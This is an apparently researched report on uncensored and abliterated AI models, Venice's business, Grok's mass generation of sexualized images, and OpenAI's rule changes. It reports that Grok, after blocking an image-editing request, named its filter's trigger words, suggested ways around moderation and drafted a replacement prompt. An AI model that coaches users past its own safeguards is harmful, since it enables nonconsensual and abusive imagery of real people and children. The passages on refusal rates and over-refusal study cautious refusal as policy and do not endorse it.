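10a Labs describes Venice as the most commercially developed service it found. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees and Jesse Proudman, who had sold a cloud company to IBM, founded it in 2024. Customers can choose among more than 200 models. Venice hosts some of these itself and forwards requests for others to OpenAI and Anthropic without identifying the customer, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026).

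Venice sells privacy and permissiveness together. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that Venice removes many of the filters that competing products use and says it keeps no record of customers' prompts. Voorhees says he wants "an open and unrestricted AI platform for at least a few hundred million people". The company concedes that its lighter safeguards raise questions about misuse and says it has some protections against illegal activity.

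OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* advertised the model that Venice commissioned as "one of the most uncensored AI experiences currently available", with a refusal rate of 2.2%, against 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The announcement does not identify the requests used to measure these rates. Refusals were rare in Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, so whoever ran the test must have chosen requests that mainstream models tend to refuse, rather than ones typical of ordinary use.

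OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists the model at a low price, $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.90 per million of output. Venice's own service charges $0.50 per million tokens of input for a role-play version and also sells image generators for sexual content. In Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, the developers say they set out to make "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", and that Venice made the result the default model for all its users.

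In July 2026 Venice raised $65 million at an equity valuation of $1 billion. The company said it had more than 3.5 million registered users, processed 1.3 trillion tokens a month and had become profitable in the first quarter. The Block reported annualized revenue of over $70 million without giving a source. These figures do not include the number of regular or paying users.

They also don't show how much customers will pay to avoid refusals. At $0.90 per million tokens, 1.3 trillion a month would bring in about $14 million a year, a fifth of the reported revenue. If both figures are right, most of the money comes from subscriptions, more expensive models or other products. Some subscribers may want privacy, or one account for many models, and care little about refusals. Venice also sells a cryptocurrency token that holders can use to get computing capacity, which gives people another reason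 to sign up.

Companion and role-play apps are the other main business, but there is less data on them. Lin and colleagues identified 188 web applications in seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. These applications offered services including erotic role-play, unfiltered chat and help with hacking. One companion app, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, the app would earn about $3.4 million a year. At least a quarter of the open models behind the 52 applications were used in breach of their licences, so developers can't rely on a licence to prevent the uses it forbids.

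### The case for models that do not refuse

Defenders of uncensored models appeal first to adult autonomy. In *Access to uncensored and/or abliterated AI models*, a request to the search company Kagi, a user objects that withholding such models "assumes we cannot responsibly handle sensitive information". Weidmann compares AI models to search engines and says criminal use is a consequence of their being tools. He also objects that a few large companies decide what is acceptable for everyone, and warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

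An abliterated model can encourage a user to act on dangerous information, which a page of search results containing the same facts doesn't do. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, has seen such models cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

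Defenders of uncensored models also make a narrower argument, that the models are useful for research. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, says that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity work. Hunter says that police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Flick finds the research argument plausible but isn't persuaded, because anyone can get a publicly released model, which makes misuse hard to prevent. Providers could give verified police and security researchers access without releasing a model publicly, but researchers whom no provider approves would still lack access.

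Fiction provides a stronger argument for permissiveness, and it applies to mainstream firms as well as hobbyists. A novelist writing a frightening villain needs a model that will write violence, and the request is seldom dangerous. If mainstream chatbots refuse, some writers will turn to an uncensored model that also answers questions about explosives. Sokhansanj suggests letting users adjust a model to their own values, so that people who want one restriction lifted don't feel they have to use a model with no restrictions.

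Privacy is a good reason to run a model at home, but not to remove its refusals. Proudman points out that a breach, a disgruntled employee or a subpoena could expose what people tell a chatbot about their health or legal troubles. An unaltered open-weight model on the user's own computer protects against this as well as an uncensored one does. Venice sells privacy and the absence of refusals together, which makes them look inseparable, but a company could sell either alone.

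### Evidence of criminal use

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware tools, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is broad enough to include some unpleasant but lawful uses. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the models and reports no human check of the results. The other 75% of applications were ambiguous. About 37% of all applications were general chatbots, and 16% processed documents. Document tools have no obvious criminal purpose, so some of their makers may only have wanted to keep refusals from interrupting routine work.

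The malicious tools seem to have small followings. One GitHub user built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model, and the more popular one had 201 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. All 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. Stars are a poor measure of how many people ran a program, and criminals have reasons not to star the tools they use.

Lin and colleagues looked at three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. Some of the role-play material the team found on uncensored applications involved children.

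According to Alice, a member of another cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and someone recommended Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower.

These cases show that criminals and extremists seek out uncensored models, but not how much harm the models have added. The people who wrote the forum posts may have exaggerated. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer, so there is no count of successful crimes to compare with the number of downloads.

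### Whether this market can press on mainstream firms

An uncensored model puts pressure on a mainstream firm if customers leave for it or threaten to. Download figures suggest that few do. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across his 8,608 repositories, although figures were missing for about a tenth of them. A single ordinary open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads overstate the number of users because one person may download a model several times, but they leave out people who use a copy hosted online.

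Venice would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach Voorhees's figure of a few hundred million people. It also depends on its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it offers to customers. Venice benefits from the quality of those models, but they keep their trained refusals when used through it.

The capability of uncensored models matters more than how many people use them now, because a good enough one could gain users quickly. The gap between open and closed models has narrowed. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government, put open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. A September 2026 Mozilla report put the gap between leading closed American models and their open competitors at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

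The uncensored models that people run are much further behind. In 10a Labs's data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on a laptop or a home graphics card. Sokhansanj also found that the most common size was about 8 billion. Venice's commissioned model has 24 billion parameters, and its knowledge stopped at April 2024, though it came out in July 2025. The leading open models are far larger, so a user who wants one without refusals must rent powerful machines or find a company that hosts an altered version.

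The risky-prompt segment that Kireyev and Vitorino modelled is likely to divide by task. Uncensored models can already compete for fiction, role-play and casual chat, where moderate ability is enough, and a novelist may be happy with a 24-billion-parameter model. A software company probably won't give up the best coding assistant to avoid an occasional refusal. In demanding professional work, the rival is more often a strong open model with its refusals intact, such as the one some cyber defenders switched to in July 2026. Chinese open models also compete with American firms on price, and a firm learns nothing about its refusal threshold from a customer who leaves to save money.

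Open models also make closed models' refusals less effective. A refusal can keep a dangerous capability from an attacker only while no open model has it. Once one does, someone can strip out its refusals, and the attacker no longer needs the closed model. If Mozilla's estimate held for every subject, a strict firm's safeguards would give the rest of the world about four months before that happened, which is useful time for fixing software flaws. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and patch weaknesses may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

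The four months are an average, so an open model may score close to a closed model overall but be much weaker at one dangerous task. A firm that loosened its safeguards because "the information is out there" would need evidence about that task, and the counts of uncensored models don't provide it.

### Proposed restrictions and the charge of self-interest

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended an NCITE demonstration of abliterated models. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easy it was to get such software on "kind of the black market". Anyone can download the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets, according to WNYC's version of the NPR story.

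One approach would make the sites that host the models responsible for controlling them. Hugging Face's content policy already forbids models that enable the worst uses, but Lin and colleagues found that the site acts only after users report a model. 10a Labs thinks that targeting the people who copy models would have a wider effect than targeting those who make them, because at least 1,055 accounts make uncensored models, while three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three has since left Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified had already spread to five other platforms, and Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites remove abliterated models.

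Removing the copiers would also affect lawful users, because copiers compress ordinary models too. Uncensored models make up only 6% of the output of one of the top three copiers. Copiers also made many of the 73 copies of the model Venice commissioned, so a rule against them would affect a legal business as well as the malware tools.

Developers can also make models safer before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Early research suggests that filtering material on biological weapons out of the training data can reduce how much dangerous information a model gives, even after someone removes its refusals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents. Those duties suit large laboratories but would do little about a hobbyist who alters a small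 model that is already public.

In the United States, the debate has become linked to competition from China. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. It also cites an Axios report from July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, believes many of these safety concerns are sincere. But he argues the companies lack strong defences against cheaper rivals, and warns against letting them "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of their appeals for a slower pace "very suspicious" and thinks the companies are worried about both safety and business.

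The warnings can be true even if they have a commercial motive. People with no stake in OpenAI's sales have shown that anyone can remove an open model's refusals, and Flick, who recognises the commercial motive, still thinks the danger is real. The motive matters more when firms propose rules, because a firm can describe a risk accurately and then favour rules that burden only its competitors.

Restrictions on Chinese models would leave much of the uncensored ecosystem unaffected. 10a Labs traced 57% of the models it catalogued to Western originals and 38% to Chinese ones. Chinese models have been the base for roughly half of new entries since mid-2025, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen models are so widely used. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and France's Mistral together account for 84% of the Western entries with an identifiable base.

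## Grok and the sale of fewer restrictions

Most makers of uncensored models are hobbyists or small companies that modify models trained by others. xAI trains its own large models and has advertised fewer refusals since it launched Grok on November 3, 2023. The launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), described a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

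In the same post, xAI said it wanted to empower users "subject to the law" and promised to work on reliable safeguards against catastrophic misuse. It was offering to answer lawful questions that rivals declined, but did not promise to answer everything.

The first Grok was weaker than the best rival models. By xAI's figures, it scored 73% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, and 23.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 42.5%. Permissiveness gave a late entrant something to offer besides ability, which fits Kireyev and Vitorino's finding that weaker models can compete for users who make risky requests. But xAI described Grok's live access to posts on X, rather than its permissiveness, as a "unique and fundamental advantage". At first, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's xAI Reveals Grok, An AI Chatbot That Answers 'Spicy Questions'*,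 only selected US users who paid $16 a month for X's top subscription could try it.

### Looseness as a setting

xAI later turned permissiveness into settings that users could switch on. It added an "unhinged" voice mode in February 2025 and animated companion characters in July, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman. In August it released Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* describes Unhinged as a combative personality and Spicy as a way to make sexual images and videos. Users could create an image from a text prompt, then pick a preset from a menu to turn it into a sexualized clip, according to Oregon's account in a later lawsuit, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* summarizes.

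SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. In the list of business risks it gave investors, SpaceX said the two modes produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

Musk has said the adult setting was meant to allow images of imaginary adults with bare upper bodies, according to *Θύμα παιδικής κακοποίησης μηνύει την εταιρεία του Μασκ*, To Thema Online's Greek account of a Guardian report. Such a setting relaxes restrictions on fictional nudity but not on images of real people and children. xAI's safeguards failed to maintain that distinction.

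### The undressing images

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. With a short typed instruction, a user could have Grok remove a person's clothes, put them in a bikini or place them in a sexual pose, according to an Independent story carried by Newswav. Grok then posted the results on X from its own account.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many sexualized images Grok's account posted between December 29 and January 8. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the account's 4,621,335 posts with images from that period and sorted them with the help of AI. It classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million images in 11 days. In 101 of the sampled images, a photorealistic sexualized figure appeared to be a child, which scales up to 23,338 images.

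Sampling error alone would put the second figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and classification errors could widen that range. CCDH could not tell whether the people shown had consented, whether the original photographs were already sexualized or whether any given image was illegal. Some later accounts omit these cautions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a claim CCDH did not establish.

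The overall scale is better supported. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports a New York Times count of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, close to CCDH's figure for women over 11 days. Sexualized pictures were also the main thing Grok's account posted in those days.

xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. It said it had stopped users from making pictures of people in revealing clothing where that was illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and some bans ended after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Cleaning up took longer. Of the 101 images in CCDH's sample that appeared to show children,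 29 were still on X on January 15. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports.

The restrictions were also easy to get around, as the Reuters test showed in February. Investigators for the state of Virginia later found that Grok sometimes blocked an editing request but carried out nearly the same instruction when it was worded differently. When they asked why it had blocked a request, Grok listed the words that had triggered the filter, suggested ways to avoid moderation and drafted a replacement prompt, which it then carried out.

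### Where the cases stand

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. In October it said it was now deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. X changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

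Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue, on November 23, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, which cites Reuters. Both states argue under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about what Grok would block. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also argues that the companies profited, because subscribers could still make the images after January. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

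In a proposed class action in California, a woman whose childhood abuse images have circulated online for about 20 years alleges that Grok used them to make new ones. She also claims that xAI feeds such outputs back into Grok's training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. xAI has itself sued a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*.

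| Case | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, investigating X | Open | Vergnolle |
| Ofcom, investigating X | Ofcom is deciding whether X broke the law | The News International |
| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX, X and two xAI entities | Filed in November; no court findings yet | Tom's Guide |
| Proposed class action over abuse images | Filed in federal court in California | Law360 |
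| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, over images of herself | The company denies liability | IBTimes UK |
| xAI against users accused of making abuse material | First suit in July; two more users in late August | Stanciuc; To Thema Online |

### The company's defence

xAI's general position is reasonable. If a chatbot is to serve people "of all backgrounds and political views", as the launch post put it, the law is a more neutral place to draw the line than one company's taste. Legislators make laws in public and courts can review them, while a firm's usage policy can change overnight. Adults may lawfully look at fictional nudity, and an insulting voice mode mostly affects the person who switched it on.

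The company condemns sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people made without consent. X's safety team says it blocked such requests and helped police pursue the people behind them. It says these people deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get around the safeguards. xAI takes that argument further in its August suits against users, where it asks two men facing criminal charges to pay its costs in the cases their victims brought against it. In Asato's case, the company argues that an obviously fictitious AI image can't breach a person's right to privacy.

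In January, users needed no elaborate jailbreak to make millions of sexualized images with a feature that X had put in front of them, and Grok's own account published the results. Someone who sets out to make abuse images is plainly responsible for doing so, and no provider can stop every determined user, but that argument fits this episode poorly. The comparison with a camera or photo editor, whose maker doesn't answer for each picture, also fails when the tool suggests how to avoid its own filter, as Virginia's investigators say Grok did.

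### What permissiveness earned

Fortune (2026) reports that 117 million people used Grok and 1.9 million of them, or 1.6%, paid for a Grok plan. Roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025. If all 1.9 million paid $10 a month, the cheapest US price, they would bring in $228 million a year. SpaceX's AI division, which also includes X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing for the share sale.

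*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, askhoma's repost of a WIRED story, has the figures closest to the January episode. Combined subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, when xAI put the image tools behind a subscription. If both increases are measured against a year earlier, the first-quarter rise was nearly twice the 2025 quarterly average. The timing fits Virginia's claim that permissiveness sold subscriptions. But 4.4 million of the 6.3 million subscribers pay for X itself, and subscriber numbers may already have been rising quickly before January. Separating the effect of the image tools from that growth would require monthly figures for Grok alone.

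Advertising revenue, by contrast, fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX blames an overhaul of its tools for advertisers and calls the drop temporary. Some advertisers may also have stayed away because of the images, but the published totals don't show which cause mattered more.

Distribution through X probably explains more of Grok's reach than permissiveness does. SpaceX calls Grok's integration with X "a key competitive differentiator" because it gives the model access to about 350 million posts a day. X also exposes a large audience to Grok, although Social Media Today calculates that only about 21% of X's users use it. Most of Grok's users pay nothing, so they may have tried it because it was already on X.

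Model quality seems to have held Grok back. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes SpaceX's AI software as overshadowed so far by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ramp, which tracks company spending on AI, puts xAI's adoption among businesses at 3%. Employers could be avoiding a chatbot known for outrageous answers, or they could simply prefer better models.

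In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at SpaceX's AI division rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* reports that SpaceX attributes the growth to wider use of Grok among businesses and consumers, its purchase of the coding company Cursor, and new cloud contracts. Most of the revenue came from renting out computing capacity. Anthropic, one of the customers, agreed to pay $15 billion a year, nearly five times the whole division's 2025 revenue. SpaceX therefore earns far more from renting computing power to a stricter rival than Grok subscriptions could bring in at their lowest price.

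### How far a large firm can go

The quickest pressure came from countries that could block Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia acted within weeks, while Ofcom had not decided its case nine months after opening it and the first US states took ten months to sue. SpaceX told investors that inquiries into sexual images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Even Malaysia and Indonesia acted after most of the images had been made, since CCDH's estimate of 3 million covers only the 11 days to January 8.

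The legal limits were also narrow. The official actions concern real people and children, and SpaceX was still offering both the spicy and unhinged modes when it filed for its share sale. xAI's January rule on pictures of people in revealing clothing applied only where such pictures were illegal, so users in countries with weaker laws faced fewer restrictions, as they would under any policy of refusing only what the law forbids.

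The European Union has since set a minimum standard for every provider by banning "nudifier" systems from December 2026. These systems generate or alter sexually explicit images so that they appear to show an identifiable person who hasn't consented. The ban covers the tool itself, so a provider can't defend itself simply by blaming the user. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the European Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they protect users from such tools. These requests don't imply that any of them broke the law, but they could lead to formal investigations.

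App stores and payment companies could act faster than courts, since a large consumer app depends on them for customers and income. But regulators and states have mostly pursued the firms that made and published the images. Neither Virginia nor Oregon named a store or a payment company as a defendant, and Grok subscriptions remained on sale after January.

Few firms could absorb the cost as easily as SpaceX. Its satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion in operating income in 2025, and Musk's companies own both Grok and the social network that distributes it. A firm that depends on business customers, or on another company's platform to reach users, would probably have to stop sooner. The rivals in Reuters' test were less permissive than Grok with images of real people, and OpenAI shelved the adult mode it had planned for ChatGPT.

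## ChatGPT's looser rules and its shelved adult mode

OpenAI had less need than xAI to sell permissiveness, because ChatGPT already led the consumer market. In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its limits on politics and some sexual content. It later planned an erotica mode but dropped it, and in 2026 it tightened its rules on violence and its rules for teenagers.

### What the February 2025 rules allowed

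OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and a major revision on February 12, 2025. The revision expanded the document from 10 pages to 63, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). In its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI justified the change by appealing to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, however controversial the subject. It argued that this matters more as AI tools increasingly shape public debate. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes another argument from the new Model Spec, that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda". On this view, a refusal also steers what the user can learn.

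The table combines OpenAI's own examples with others that *OpenAI libera “modo adulto” do ChatGPT*, a column in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, took from the document.

| Subject | What the model should do | What it should still decline |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and culture | Answer sensitive questions thoughtfully | Promoting an agenda |
| Sex | Answer questions about reproductive organs in medical terms; write erotic scenes without explicit language | Explicit material, outside uses such as medicine, education and history |
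| Extremism | Answer questions about the terrorist group ISIS | Writing a pamphlet to recruit for it |
| Weapons and privacy | Discuss the subject | Detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy |

OpenAI also meant one section of the new document to list every reason its models should refuse. A complete list makes answering the default, because declining a request for any other reason is a mistake. Under vaguer principles, a cautious model can always find a reason to decline.

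Superinteressante called the change an "adult mode", but users had nothing to switch on, and it was separate from the mode that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced eight months later. Around the time of the rule change, OpenAI also removed some of ChatGPT's warning labels, though it did not mention this in its announcement. Removing a label changes how an exchange looks but not what the model refuses. Pasch's Arena data suggest that users mind a warning much less than a refusal, so the new rules probably mattered more to them than the missing labels.

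OpenAI tested its models on a set of difficult prompts and reported that they followed the Model Spec much better than its best system from May 2024 did. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to the changed rules. The result doesn't show how many more requests ChatGPT answered, because a model could raise its score either by answering requests the rules allow or by refusing those they forbid.

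### Whether rivals caused the change

Superinteressante proposed DeepSeek, a rival Chinese company whose chatbot won many users in January 2025, as a cause. Its column said that DeepSeek blocked almost nothing apart from Chinese politics. CAISI's later jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models somewhat support this, but they don't show how the chatbot treated plain requests from ordinary users.

The timing fits, since OpenAI published the new rules within weeks of DeepSeek's surge, but its announcement named no competitor. OpenAI said the revision built on the May 2024 version and what it had learned since, and Superinteressante itself reports the company's claim that it had been preparing the change since May 2024. The revision also came with a public set of test prompts and drew on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI is unlikely to have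 done all this in a few weeks.

This evidence doesn't fully rule out DeepSeek's influence on OpenAI. A firm can bring forward a release date or loosen a single clause in a few days. It also has little reason to admit that a rival pushed it into relaxing its rules, so OpenAI's silence about competitors proves little. However, DeepSeek's popularity doesn't show that people chose it for its lack of refusals, because it also offered a capable model at a low price.

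Grok is a weaker candidate. xAI had been advertising answers to "spicy" questions since November 2023, six months before OpenAI published its first Model Spec, and Grok was less capable and had a smaller audience. Any influence it had on OpenAI may have been political. Musk was working for the Trump administration in February 2025, so it is hard to separate competitive pressure from government pressure.

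ICAI counts the revision among the policy changes that large technology companies made in response to the new administration. McKay, in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, relates it to earlier complaints that chatbots were politically biased and too cautious. The revision's emphasis on answering political questions without an agenda fits both accounts. But complaints about bias were common long before the election, so OpenAI could have been responding to them without any prompting from the new administration.

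Dated drafts of the document would help most in separating these causes. If the looser passages on politics and sex were already in drafts from the summer of 2024, neither DeepSeek nor the new administration could have caused them, though either might have affected when OpenAI published. If the passages first appeared in late January 2025, the case that DeepSeek prompted them would be much stronger. OpenAI's records of why subscribers cancelled would also help, by showing whether refusals were driving people to rivals.

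The subjects that OpenAI relaxed give a rougher indication of its motive. A firm trying to win DeepSeek's users would loosen its rules wherever DeepSeek answered and ChatGPT refused, which might include dangerous requests. A firm responding to political pressure would concentrate on contested political topics, and one correcting its own mistakes would start with harmless questions that its models had declined. OpenAI's published examples fit the last two patterns better, since questions about reproductive organs and ISIS are plainly harmless in most cases and the ban on bomb instructions remained. DeepSeek may have sped up OpenAI's changes, but there is little evidence that it set the new threshold.

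### The plan for erotica

In October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults", as Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* recounts. OpenAI would have verified users' ages, much as it checks professional credentials before loosening its cyber safeguards. Restrictions on sexual material would have stayed the same for minors and loosened for adults who asked for it.

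OpenAI delayed the launch of adult mode twice. Android Authority reported that the second delay, in March 2026, was to let the company concentrate on more important work. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed the hold to the newspaper, but the account of what led to it comes largely from unnamed sources.

The objections came from several groups:

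- OpenAI's own advisory board on well-being opposed the mode unanimously. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", as The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports.
- Some employees asked whether the product suited a company whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.
- Investors thought the risk to OpenAI's reputation was high for the money the mode was likely to bring in, according to Lui's *Open AI enterre son projet de conversations érotiques avec l'IA*, an article in a French magazine.

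Critics worried that sexual conversations with a chatbot might encourage unhealthy attachment and that minors might get access to them. An age check does not reduce the risk of attachment among adults.

The risk to minors depended on how well OpenAI could recognize them, and its system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors a week as adults.

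OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating more doubtful accounts as underage, but then more adults would land in the restricted version and have to prove their age. A provider faces the same tradeoff when it sets the cutoff of a content filter. An adult mode makes the tradeoff harsher, because a missed minor would get explicit material as well as the ordinary chatbot. Checking everyone's identity documents would be more accurate, but people might not want to hand over a passport before an erotic conversation, and some would prefer a private service such as Venice.

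The commercial case was weak too. Lui puts OpenAI's revenue at the time at about $20 billion a year, and the company was spending far more than it earned. Venice's reported revenue of $70 million a year, from all its products, would have added about a third of one percent to that. With ChatGPT's much bigger audience, OpenAI could have attracted many more customers than Venice has, but investors evidently did not expect enough of them to justify the risk.

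OpenAI was also cutting other consumer projects. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), it had shut down its video app Sora two days before the report, and a planned $1 billion Disney investment then collapsed. Altman wanted to put the company's limited computing power and capital into professional tools and AI agents, which earn more. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* also describes the hold as part of a focus on core projects, but reports that investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive.

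OpenAI's turn to business products explains a delay better than an indefinite hold, since a company short of staff or computing power can postpone a feature. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided, which suggests that objections to the product itself played a part. Lawsuits strengthened those objections. Parents had sued OpenAI over their children's suicides or illnesses, and on the day of the Financial Times report, a jury held Instagram and YouTube responsible for a teenager's severe depression.

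OpenAI came close to using erotica to compete for the users whom Kireyev and Vitorino's model assigns to weaker, more permissive firms, but decided against it. Thurrott and Lui both mention Grok's undressing images, published less than three months earlier, when they discuss the retreat. If that scandal influenced OpenAI, a rival's permissiveness made the market leader more cautious, the opposite of what would happen in a race to the bottom.

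On September 6, 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date and that the chatbot continued to restrict erotic requests. OpenAI has not ruled out releasing the mode, and better age checks would remove one of the objections to it.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

In the same month that Altman promised erotica for adults, OpenAI set out its plan to predict users' ages and move minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Both plans required telling adults from children. OpenAI went ahead with the protected version and shelved the one for adults.

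The company had begun work on age prediction in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In December, when it released GPT-5.2, it added rules for users under 18 to the Model Spec (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). Age prediction launched on January 20, 2026, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*, though OpenAI has since dated the launch to 2025.

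On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. It enrols people who give an age in that range or whose behaviour leads the system to classify them as underage. ChatGPT should not call itself a teenager's friend, use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also extended its parental alerts to cover signs of eating disorders, but parents still can't read their children's conversations.

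SMARTmania found the launch less new than its name suggested. OpenAI's help pages had listed nearly the same restrictions since January, including limits on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and romantic and sexual role-play. The launch mainly gathered existing rules under one name, so OpenAI tightened its limits for teenagers over about a year rather than all at once.

Outside testers then found that the product did not always follow its rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some worked worse in the new teen version than before. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts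 linked to parent accounts, and the parent accounts received no alerts. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

Its finding that some protections got worse is a reason not to judge providers' thresholds by their announcements. At the launch, Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety campaign group Fairplay, said that OpenAI's existing limits on suicide, violence and drugs either did not work or weakened over time, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, a Ukrainian site's summary of an Engadget article.

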